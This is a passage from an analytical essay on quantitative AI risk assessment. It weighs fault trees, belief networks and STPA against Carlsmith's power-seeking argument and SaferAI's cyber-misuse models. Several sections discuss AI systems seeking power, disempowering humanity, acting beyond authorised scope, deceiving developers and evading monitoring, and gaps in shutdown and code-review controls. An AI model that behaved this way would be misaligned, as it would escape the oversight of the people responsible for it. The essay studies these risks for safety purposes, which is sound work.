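The model divides human attempts to make the AI's goals safe into those that use mathematical proof, those that try to steer the AI's goals during takeoff without such proof, and all others. Each kind can fail for any of five reasons: nobody makes the attempt, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, which gives ten possible failures for each kind of attempt and thirty in all.

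Barrett and Baum also offer a version of this branch based on specific safety measures. The four measures built in before takeoff include safe goals, stable goals, and openness to training during takeoff. They do not know whether one of these would be enough or all are necessary, so they label the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving a probability to each possibility. Suppose each measure has an independent 10% chance of failing. If any one measure is enough (an AND gate), all four have to fail, and the probability is 0.0001. If all four are necessary (an OR gate), a single failure is sufficient, and the probability is 0.34. An analyst who considers the two gates equally likely gets 0.17, almost all of it from the OR gate. Knowing which gate is right would help much more than having more precise estimates for the four measures.

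ASI-PATH contains no probabilities beyond true and false. Barrett and Baum explain that many of the parameters are highly uncertain and would take significant research to quantify. The model has no stated trial or time span, and several of its nodes fail the criteria for a primary event. "Superintelligence from takeoff is possible" is a fixed fact about the world, so it is true on every trial or on none. Nobody can observe whether an ASI is open to deterrence until one exists. Other nodes, such as whether a project uses any containment, would be easier to record. The model is useful for showing where people disagree and where safeguards could act, and Barrett and Baum draw arrows from possible interventions, including research review boards and AI confinement, to the events each might influence. But nobody could update the model on a year's incidents without first rewriting many of its nodes.

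### Carlsmith's six premises

Unlike Barrett and Baum, Carlsmith gives probabilities in his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His argument concerns APS systems, which have advanced capability (they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategic awareness (they understand what they could gain by acquiring power over people). Each of his six premises is conditional on all the earlier ones, and the last column of the table gives the running product of their probabilities.

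| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
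| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. He had described the original figure as highly unstable. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

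The estimated probability depends heavily on the choice of top event. In the running product, the original estimate is 14% if the top event is $1 trillion of damage from AI systems seeking power, and 5.4% if it is permanent disempowerment. Even the lower threshold, $1 trillion, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, by Carlsmith's comparison, and a thousand times the $1 billion threshold in SB 53.

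As a fault tree, the argument is a single AND gate with six inputs. Premises 4 and 5 describe events that people could observe, although they would have to agree on why the systems caused the damage. Premises 2 and 3 describe lasting conditions, and premise 6 is the moral judgement mentioned above. Carlsmith says he has not stated the premises precisely enough for the kind of forecasting used in prediction markets. The period up to 2070 is also a single trial, so nobody can count how often each premise turns out true.

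### The objection to many steps

Some critics think splitting an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look too unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

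Arbital identifies several errors behind forecasts like this. The forecaster may fail to imagine how different the world would have to be for the earlier stages to have gone as they did. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so each added stage lowers the product, and a sceptic can make the outcome look as unlikely as they like by adding stages. Someone who never goes above 90% will give six certainties a joint probability of only 53%. Finally, the outcome may not require every stage. In Silver's list, the last stage was a fight at the party convention, which a candidate with enough delegates could avoid.

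The first error concerns conditional probabilities, and a small calculation shows how large it can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance that the candidate is weak and passes each with probability 0.4. Before the race, the chance of passing any particular stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or exactly 50%. But the chance of passing all six is

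0.2 × 0.9^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6 ≈ 0.11,

about seven times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six halves. After four successes the candidate is probably strong, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 72%. The rule of multiplying is correct as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, applies the objection to AI. Carlsmith's report includes a shorter version with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the same premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%, and thinks that even this is probably too low. He worries that Carlsmith's result comes mainly from describing catastrophe as something that needs many steps. To show the effect, he instead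 supposes that survival needs several things, namely at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would make survival only 22.5% likely. These survival figures are illustrative and are not his own estimates.

Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that a good breakdown shows how many. He gives the example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. If one underlying factor makes several premises more likely, he would make that factor a separate premise. He also doubts that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. For example, he thinks humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

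In a fault tree, this disagreement is about whether the three failures belong under an OR gate. They do if survival requires all three conditions, because the lack of any one then causes a catastrophe. Boeing's rule allows an OR gate only where each cause is enough by itself, and Carlsmith denies that each of these failures is. A belief network could represent an intermediate view, in which, for example, too little time leads to catastrophe with a probability of 0.6.

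Neglected alternatives have a similar remedy. A fault tree can put them beside the main path under an OR gate, and their probabilities then add to the total. Carlsmith's six premises describe one path, so he acknowledges that their product is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. Carlsmith would raise his estimate by only a percentage point or two to account for such routes, so they explain little of the gap between 5% and 77%. Most of the gap comes from how Carlsmith and Soares judge the premises, especially the last one in the short version, that misaligned systems would disempower humanity once deployed. Soares gives that premise 95%, and Carlsmith gives it 20%.

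Fault trees are still vulnerable to the habit of avoiding extreme probabilities, which pushes the answer up under an OR gate. In ASI-PATH, each kind of attempt to make an AI's goals safe can fail in ten ways, joined by OR gates. An analyst who treats these as independent and won't go below 5% for any of them will give the attempt at least a 40% chance of failing. One check is to build the tree twice, with coarser and finer steps, and see whether the answer changes. Carlsmith's three-premise and six-premise versions agree closely, but he concedes that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

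### An example tree

A small fault tree is enough to show how the method would work for one AI developer over one year. The top event is a catastrophe that reaches the threshold in SB 53 and involves the developer's systems. The tree has two branches, one for a system acting harmfully on its own and one for people misusing a system. The probabilities are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

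| Primary event | Probability |
|---|---|
| E1. A system attempts a seriously harmful action outside its authorised scope | 0.2 |
| E2. Technical limits let the action take effect | 0.1 |
| E3. Monitoring and response fail to contain it | 0.1 |
| E4. Someone attempts catastrophic misuse | 0.05 |
| E5. The safeguards against misuse fail | 0.02 |

The top event happens if E1, E2 and E3 all happen, or if E4 and E5 both do. The first branch has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, and the second has 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The OR gate gives

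p = 1 − (1 − p1p2p3)(1 − p4p5) = 1 − 0.998 × 0.999 ≈ 0.003,

or about one catastrophe in 330 years.

The definitions need more detail before anyone could record these events. An action is "seriously harmful" if it could reach the SB 53 threshold when left unchecked. "Authorised scope" means the written limits on what the system may do, which the developer must set before the year begins. If there are several attempts in a year, E2 and E3 refer to the most serious one. Without that rule, technical limits might fail on one attempt and monitoring on another, and the tree would count a catastrophe that never happened. A developer whose systems made dozens of serious attempts a year would do better to treat each attempt, rather than each year, as a trial.

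E2, E3 and E5 are barrier failures, so their probabilities are conditional. E2 has a probability of 0.1 given an attempt, and E3 has a probability of 0.1 given that the action has taken effect. The calculation also uses these probabilities for years without an attempt, which is right only if the events are independent. Independence is doubtful, since a system that can get past technical limits may also be good at evading monitoring.

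No primary event in this tree can cause the top event on its own, whereas any of the eleven in the re-entry tree could. Halving the probability of E1, E2 or E3 would reduce the top event's probability from 0.003 to 0.002, while halving that of E4 or E5 would reduce it to 0.0025. Small errors matter most for E5. If its true probability is 0.03 instead of 0.02, the top event's probability rises by 0.0005, but an error of the same size in E1 adds only 0.0001.

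Because every path runs through an AND gate, records of the separate events could be very informative, but they would accumulate slowly. With these probabilities, a system's attempt would test the technical limits in about one year in five. An action would take effect, and monitoring and response would have to contain it, in only one year in fifty.

Official reports would capture only some of these precursors. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Most of the categories require an injury, a death or harm on a catastrophic scale. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception is exempt if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If a system openly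 attempted a harmful action and the technical limits blocked it, E1 would have happened, but the developer would probably not have to report it. The office will publish yearly summaries from 2027, but these will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders could not use them to count one developer's events.

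## What a fault tree leaves out

The second of the six conditions is that the tree includes every path to the top event. A tree of a complicated system is unlikely to meet this condition in full. The analysts may miss a branch. Parts may also interact in harmful ways even when none of them has failed. Some dangers build up through feedback or gradual change, which is hard to draw as a fixed set of yes-or-no events. The best evidence on how much such gaps matter comes from nuclear power, where a serious accident happened a few years after the first large fault tree study.

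### Branches nobody thought of

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. Two years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but considered it impossible, even in concept, for any fault tree to be mathematically complete. An analyst can at most give reasonable assurance that the omitted paths contribute little.

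The group asked whether the study had missed any accident path that would at least double the overall risk. Nobody had found one in the three years since publication. Commercial reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt, and if the study had overlooked major paths, precursors might have begun to appear. Some members concluded that unidentified paths would multiply the estimate by a small factor at most, not by ten or more. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method on a system this complex to show with confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience alone could establish. The group was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed.

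The NRC (1979) issued its response to the review on 18 January. On 28 March, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, and then stuck open. The President's Commission on the accident found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and the reactor lost coolant for more than two hours.

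The study's team had partly anticipated this. NRC historian Thomas Wellock points out in *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's short history of the project, that the team had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

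The study was much less informative about the plant at Three Mile Island. It analysed two reactors in detail, neither of them at that site, and extended the results to 98 others. The plant had its own safety analysis, but the American Nuclear Society (ANS) reports that this left out coolant losses from very small breaks. Nobody knew at the time that the plant would respond very differently to a stuck relief valve than to the small breaks that the analysis did cover. A branch for small coolant losses and operator error was correct, but too general to show which light would mislead the operators.

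AI developers have less information to work from. Jackson and colleagues report from their workshop with 22 experts that there is no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of the steps in an attack, and there are no historical cases of loss of control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

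Defining events broadly only partly solves this problem. In the example tree, "someone attempts catastrophic misuse" (E4) covers every kind of misuse, including kinds nobody has imagined. But the 0.02 probability that the safeguards fail (E5) would probably come from tests against kinds people had already thought of. The estimate would then leave out the unimagined kinds, and that omission is harder to see than an event missing from the tree.

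### Harm without a failed part

The indicator light at Three Mile Island worked as designed, but it showed the command sent to a valve, and the operators needed to know the valve's actual position. An engineer who checks a plant by asking what would happen if each part broke could easily miss this problem, because the light wasn't broken.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is meant to find problems of this kind. It treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, sends commands to a process, receives feedback and acts on its current picture of the process. STPA looks for unsafe control actions instead of failed parts. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe four steps:

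1. List the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how this could come about, through the controller's decision, the feedback, the delivery of the command or the response of the process.

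Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose coding agents work on its own software. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. They chose not to use fault trees because these trace accidents to failures of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

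One command in their model is the safety team's order to shut down an agent. The order is unsafe if it comes too late, which may happen because the approval procedure is slow or the alert is waiting in a queue. Even a timely order may not help if automated systems have already passed on the agent's output. An unnecessary shutdown can also do harm by eroding trust and making staff slower to issue or obey the next order. With help from a language model, the researchers produced about 250 such scenarios and grouped them into 35 types.

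Code review can go wrong in a similar way, even when the monitor and the reviewer both work as the company specified. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring that examines an agent's work after the session has ended, so a monitor may flag a dangerous change correctly, but only after a reviewer has approved it. The reviewer will often have read the agent's own explanation first, and may end up checking that the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

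The study also found gaps in companies' published safety plans. For example, the plans specify who can approve internal use of a new model before a full audit, but not who can restrict its use.

These are candidate hazards for a made-up company, reconstructed from public documents. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of them occur in practice, and they accept that other analysts would have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. STPA does not guarantee that analysts will find every hazard either.

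A fault tree can usually include scenarios like these once someone has found them. Lewis and colleagues argue that fault trees are not fundamentally flawed, because a tree is only a way of writing down logic. In the example tree, a late response already counts as a failure of monitoring and response (E3). The systems-theoretic critique applies most strongly to how analysts search for events and what they measure. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful actions and the response comes too late for 10% of those it catches. The probability of E3 is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.145. An analyst who counts only the actions the monitor misses would put it at 0.05.

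### Feedback and gradual change

Controls that weaken over time are harder to represent in a fault tree. Carlucci and colleagues examined this problem with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which is used to study how ordinary variation in linked activities can combine to cause an accident. In one pattern, a company grants more and more exceptions to its permission rules and removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while a fixed number of reviewers face a growing volume of code. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them are made under the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety.

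If such a drift doubled the probabilities of the three barrier failures in the example tree (E2, E3 and E5), the first branch would go from 0.002 to 0.008 and the second from 0.001 to 0.002, so the probability of the top event would rise from 0.003 to 0.010. A tree drawn before the drift would still give 0.003. Updating could even lower that estimate while the risk rose, because the quiet months that led the company to relax its controls would count as evidence that harmful attempts (E1) are rare.

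In another pattern, the agent writes code and tests that become part of the company's codebase, which later agents use as a guide. Any systematic bias in the agent's work then gets into the tests that should catch it. This creates a loop, which a belief network cannot contain. The usual solution is to give each event a separate copy for each period, so that this month's code influences next month's tests. With monthly copies over a year, the five events of the example tree become sixty, and someone has to estimate how strongly each month affects the next. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible, but it requires many extra parameters. Their alternative is to keep the model static and replace it often.

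Yes-or-no events also leave out differences of degree. Lewis and colleagues observe that a real valve may leak instead of being fully open or closed, and that some fires are small while others burn for hours. Similarly, containing an AI system's harmful action after ten minutes is different from containing it after ten days. A belief network can give an event more than two states, such as "contained early", "contained late" and "not contained", but this requires a longer probability table.

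None of this covers a system that deliberately adapts to its controls. Functional resonance analysis assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trying to evade monitoring would violate that assumption.

### Ranking risks and setting a lower bound

Defenders of fault trees reply that an incomplete tree can still show which paths and safeguards matter most. The Reactor Safety Study, for example, found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to the core-melt probability of the pressurised-water reactor it examined. By the time of the 1978 review, the problem had already been dealt with at the affected reactors, and that improvement did not depend on the total probability being right. Lewis and colleagues therefore wanted the NRC to make more use of the study's rankings and to be wary of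 its absolute probabilities. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two models may disagree widely about expected damage and still agree on which of several measures would help most.

The defenders also say an incomplete tree gives a lower bound, since any missing cause would raise the total. The workshop experts suggested that many current AI risk models are in effect lower bounds for this reason. Jackson and colleagues consider such estimates useful for comparing measures but less suitable for setting a risk threshold or showing that a system is safe, because those uses require an upper bound.

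A lower bound can show that a risk exceeds a limit, but not that it is within one. If a regulator allowed an annual risk of 0.001, the example tree's 0.003 would show that the developer exceeded the limit. If the limit were 0.01, the same result would not show that the developer met it.

But an incomplete tree gives a lower bound only if its probabilities are not too high and it leaves out no safeguards. A missing safeguard makes the estimate too high. Suppose that when a developer fails to contain its system's action, outsiders such as the company under attack prevent a catastrophe half the time. The first branch of the example tree then has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.002, and the total falls from 0.003 to 0.002.

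The Reactor Safety Study had errors in both directions. Its treatment of common causes was inadequate, which may have made the estimate too low. But it also gave little credit to people's ability to improvise during an accident, as workers had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, only that its margin of error was too narrow. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, had reached a more favourable verdict in its own reviews. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were at worst too low by a factor of less than four, and were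 more likely too high, in which case the study's incomplete fault tree did not give a lower bound.

### A residual cause

An analyst can represent the missing paths by adding one more event, "a catastrophe occurs in some way not listed", with probability λ. An OR gate joins it to the rest of the tree. If the listed branches have a total probability of q, and the residual cause is independent of them, then

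p = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − λ).

With q = 0.003 from the example tree and λ = 0.01, p is about 0.013, and more than three-quarters of the risk lies outside the tree. If the developer proved that none of the five named events could happen, p would fall only to 0.01. Better evidence about those events makes q more precise but has no effect on λ, so even a thorough study of them could leave the overall estimate almost as uncertain as before.

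If safeguards do not affect the residual cause, including it does not change their ranking. A safeguard that lowers q by some amount lowers p by (1 − λ) times that amount, so with λ = 0.01 every benefit shrinks by the same 1%.

General safeguards such as monitoring and response may also stop accidents that nobody foresaw. Within the example tree, halving the probability of E3 lowers the estimated risk by 0.001, the same as halving that of E1. Suppose, however, that half of the residual risk λ could only materialise if monitoring and response failed. Halving the probability of E3 would then also cut λ from 0.01 to 0.0075, for a total reduction of about 0.0035. The incomplete tree would therefore understate the benefit of better monitoring and response by a factor of more than three.

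Two kinds of evidence do bear on λ. The first is the absence of catastrophes. If λ has a Beta(1, 99) prior, with a mean of 0.01, ten years without a catastrophe lower the mean to 0.0091, and a hundred such years halve it. The second is the share of precursors that fit no branch of the tree, which is the kind of evidence that reassured some of the Lewis group. Suppose that 5 out of 20 serious incidents fit no branch, and that unlisted paths produce recorded precursors in the same proportion to their risk as listed ones. Then about a quarter of the risk lies outside the tree, which makes λ about 0.001. If λ were 0.01, we would expect roughly 15 of the 20 incidents to fit no branch.

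This second estimate is reliable only if its assumption about proportions holds. Staff may be less likely to record an incident that fits none of their categories. An analyst can also stretch a broad event like E1 to cover almost any surprise after the fact, so analysts should write down what each branch includes before looking at the incidents.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A residual cause allows for missing branches but assumes that the rest of the analysis is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the broader possibility that the argument behind an estimate is flawed. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

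P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A risk report gives only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. In one example, that probability is one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

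Ord and colleagues argue that a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model derived from it, and correct calculations. For a fault tree, the theory includes the idea that the disaster breaks down into events with meaningful probabilities, and the model is the particular tree. Calculation errors are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly through rounding and transcription. The error in the re-entry study's sampler is another example of a calculation error.

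For the example tree, suppose the probability is 0.95 that the theory is adequate, 0.85 that the model is adequate if the theory is, and 0.99 that the calculations are correct. The probability that the argument is sound is then about 0.8. If the probability of a catastrophe is 0.05 when the argument is unsound, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.003 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.012. Adding a residual cause with a probability of 0.01 gives a similar result, and an analyst who uses both corrections has to avoid counting missing branches twice.

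One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean the risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues agree in general but reply that when an estimate is extremely low, nearly any alternative is higher. That reply is weaker for the example tree, whose estimate of 0.003 is not extremely low. If the chance of a catastrophe given an unsound argument were 0.001 instead of 0.05, the overall probability would be 0.0026, slightly below the tree's estimate.

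Another objection is that even a good argument always has some chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument can reduce that chance. If two arguments each have a one in five chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in twenty-five. Jackson and colleagues also favour using several models with different structures. But two fault trees built from the same published list of AI risks will tend to leave out the same things, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is complete. An STPA study searches for hazards differently, so it is a better check on a tree's branches, although it produces no probability to compare with the tree's 0.003.

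## Estimating probabilities for events that have never happened

The third of the six conditions is that the priors are meaningful, in that they express what somebody knows about the events. The engineers in the re-entry study, who compared possible causes two at a time, had at least worked with the hardware. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so people who build AI risk models start from crime statistics, AI systems' test scores, and the judgement of experts, some of whom are simulated with language models. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has made the most detailed attempt so far.

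### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack. One of these, a ransomware attack on a small company, shows where the method's numbers come from.

The first step is to choose a scenario by combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations, and the nine it kept range from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. In the ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten professionals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands payment.

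The second step splits the risk into factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability of success is split again into the stages of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attacker must succeed at every stage, so the stages form an AND gate.

The third step is to set a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI. The researchers use crime reports, security companies' surveys and an expert's advice to estimate that ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs about $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million a year. Some of these inputs are uncertain. For example, the sources' figures for the average ransom paid by companies of all sizes range from about $0.55 million to $3.9 million. To see whether a reviewer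 would notice bad numbers, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, and the expert objected to all three.

The fourth step is to choose an indicator of what an AI system can do. SaferAI uses two benchmarks, or sets of standard test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. The benchmarks sometimes match a factor only loosely. SaferAI uses Cybench for the chance that a victim pays the ransom because Cybench includes cryptography tasks, but concedes that neither benchmark is ideal.

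In the fifth step, experts connect the indicator to each factor. They suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve, and that the attackers have full use of that system. They then give a best guess for the factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. After a discussion led by superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, they estimate again. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had about 50 estimates to make. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security experts, and one human expert checked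 its answers for implausible values.

The last step combines the estimates by simulation. The researchers fit a distribution to each answer. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. Multiplying only the most likely values would be quicker but misleading. In the ransomware model with the AI of late 2025, those values for the nine uncertain stages multiply to 0.11, while the simulated probability of success peaks at about 0.016, with 90% of the results between 0.004 and 0.15. The peak is lower because several stages have wide ranges, and one low value can make the whole product small.

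### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs, because language models can write personalised emails and collect information about their recipients. The expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues noticed that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline, which cuts off the high values that pull up an average. The expected damage can therefore fall even if the best guess barely changes.

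For the small-company ransomware scenario, Claude's estimates give these annual damages:

| Ability of the AI | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solves every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top row spans a factor of about 200. Its most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but AI may still have made a difference, because the baseline is a simple product and the most likely value in a lopsided distribution like this one is well below the average.

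The nine human experts, asked about the same scenario, expected AI to increase the risk far more than Claude did, in some cases by over ten times as much. Their probability estimates were close to Claude's, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but Claude's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, lowering three of them by 70% each makes the product about 37 times smaller.

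The human experts also disagreed with each other, and their estimates of quantities differed more as the benchmark task got harder. An expert whose estimate is far from the group average has a reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One estimate was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI ability.

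Murray and colleagues advise against using the numbers for decisions, and SaferAI has not yet compared them with records of real incidents. Still, cybercrime is a favourable case because it has a baseline. In the example tree, a similar exercise could inform the estimates for attempted misuse (E4) and perhaps the safeguards (E5). For harmful actions by the AI system itself (E1 to E3), there is no AI-free baseline, according to the methodology paper, and SaferAI is working on a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

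### Estimates in bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessors should not aim for precise probabilities when there are few or no historical data. Its assessors place each likelihood in a band spanning a factor of ten, such as 1% to 10%, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. The paper suggests estimating the likelihood of a harmful scenario by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does.

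A band is easier to defend than a point estimate, but bands widen quickly when multiplied. Suppose each of the five probabilities in the example tree lies in a band spanning a factor of ten, with the original figure in the middle on a logarithmic scale. The probability of the top event is then 0.00016 if every probability is at the bottom of its band and 0.07, more than 400 times as high, if every one is at the top. If the errors are unrelated, such extremes are unlikely, and about 90% of the results fall between 0.001 and 0.015. But if the same assessor places all five events and is generally too optimistic, the errors will all be in the same direction, and the wider range applies.

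### A network for setting thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a belief network to decide when a risk has become intolerable. They reviewed AI developers' safety frameworks and found that most define thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI's framework, for example, counts the risk as high if a model can automate cyber operations from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Such a threshold doesn't show how likely harm is, or how much a safeguard would reduce it.

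In the proposed network, the analyst would use benchmark results, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and other evaluations to estimate the probabilities, then revise them as new evidence came in. Jackson and colleagues sketch how this would work for phishing but do not commit to a particular threshold.

SaferAI's models are also belief networks, but sparse ones, in which the probability of each stage of an attack depends only on the benchmark score and on success at the previous stage. Murray and colleagues point out that this is enough to calculate the overall probability of success but not to answer every question, such as how likely one stage is to succeed given that another has. This seriously limits Bayesian updating. If an incident showed that attackers got past one defence, an analyst would want to know what this implies about the other defences, but the network lacks the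 probabilities needed to calculate it.

### The price of a richer network

The conditional probability table for an event with k yes-or-no causes has 2^k entries, so five causes require 32 estimates and ten require 1,024. Experts who found 50 estimates a burden could not carefully fill in the larger table.

Another option is to keep the separate estimates and add a correlation for each pair of factors. With n factors there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the ten factors of the ransomware model would need 45 correlations, almost as many numbers as each expert already supplies. SaferAI considered doing this with copulas, functions that join separate distributions into a joint one, but decided against them because it was unclear whether the benefit would outweigh the harm from badly estimated correlations.

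A rule called noisy-OR is much cheaper. Each cause j has a probability p_j of producing the event by itself, and a "leak" p_0 covers causes that are not in the model. The probability of the event is then

P = 1 − (1 − p_0) × (the product of 1 − p_j over all the causes that are present).

Noisy-OR needs only k + 1 numbers for k causes, so ten causes need 11 numbers instead of the 1,024 in a full table. But the analyst has to assume that each cause works separately, neither strengthening nor weakening the others. Suppose a stolen password alone gives an attacker a 5% chance of breaking in, and a disabled second login check alone does the same. If nothing else could cause a break-in, noisy-OR gives just under 10% when both are present. In reality, an attacker with the password and no second check to pass would probably get in. A full table could record this, and it needs only four entries for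 two causes.

The leak accounts for unlisted causes of a single event, as the residual cause does for a whole tree. SaferAI sets it to zero for simplicity, although Murray and colleagues do not claim to have included every path to success.

### How accurate are the estimators?

Nobody can compare an estimated probability of catastrophe with the true one, so Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, test language models on related questions with known answers. They took published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to predict it from the rest. They ran the panels with several models. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models from 2025, the correlation between predictions and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a simple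 average of the other scores. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the AI agents and benchmarks.

The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Suppose an analyst treats a range of 0.01 to 0.1 as a 90% interval, but such ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. If the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the real 90% interval is about 0.003 to 0.3.

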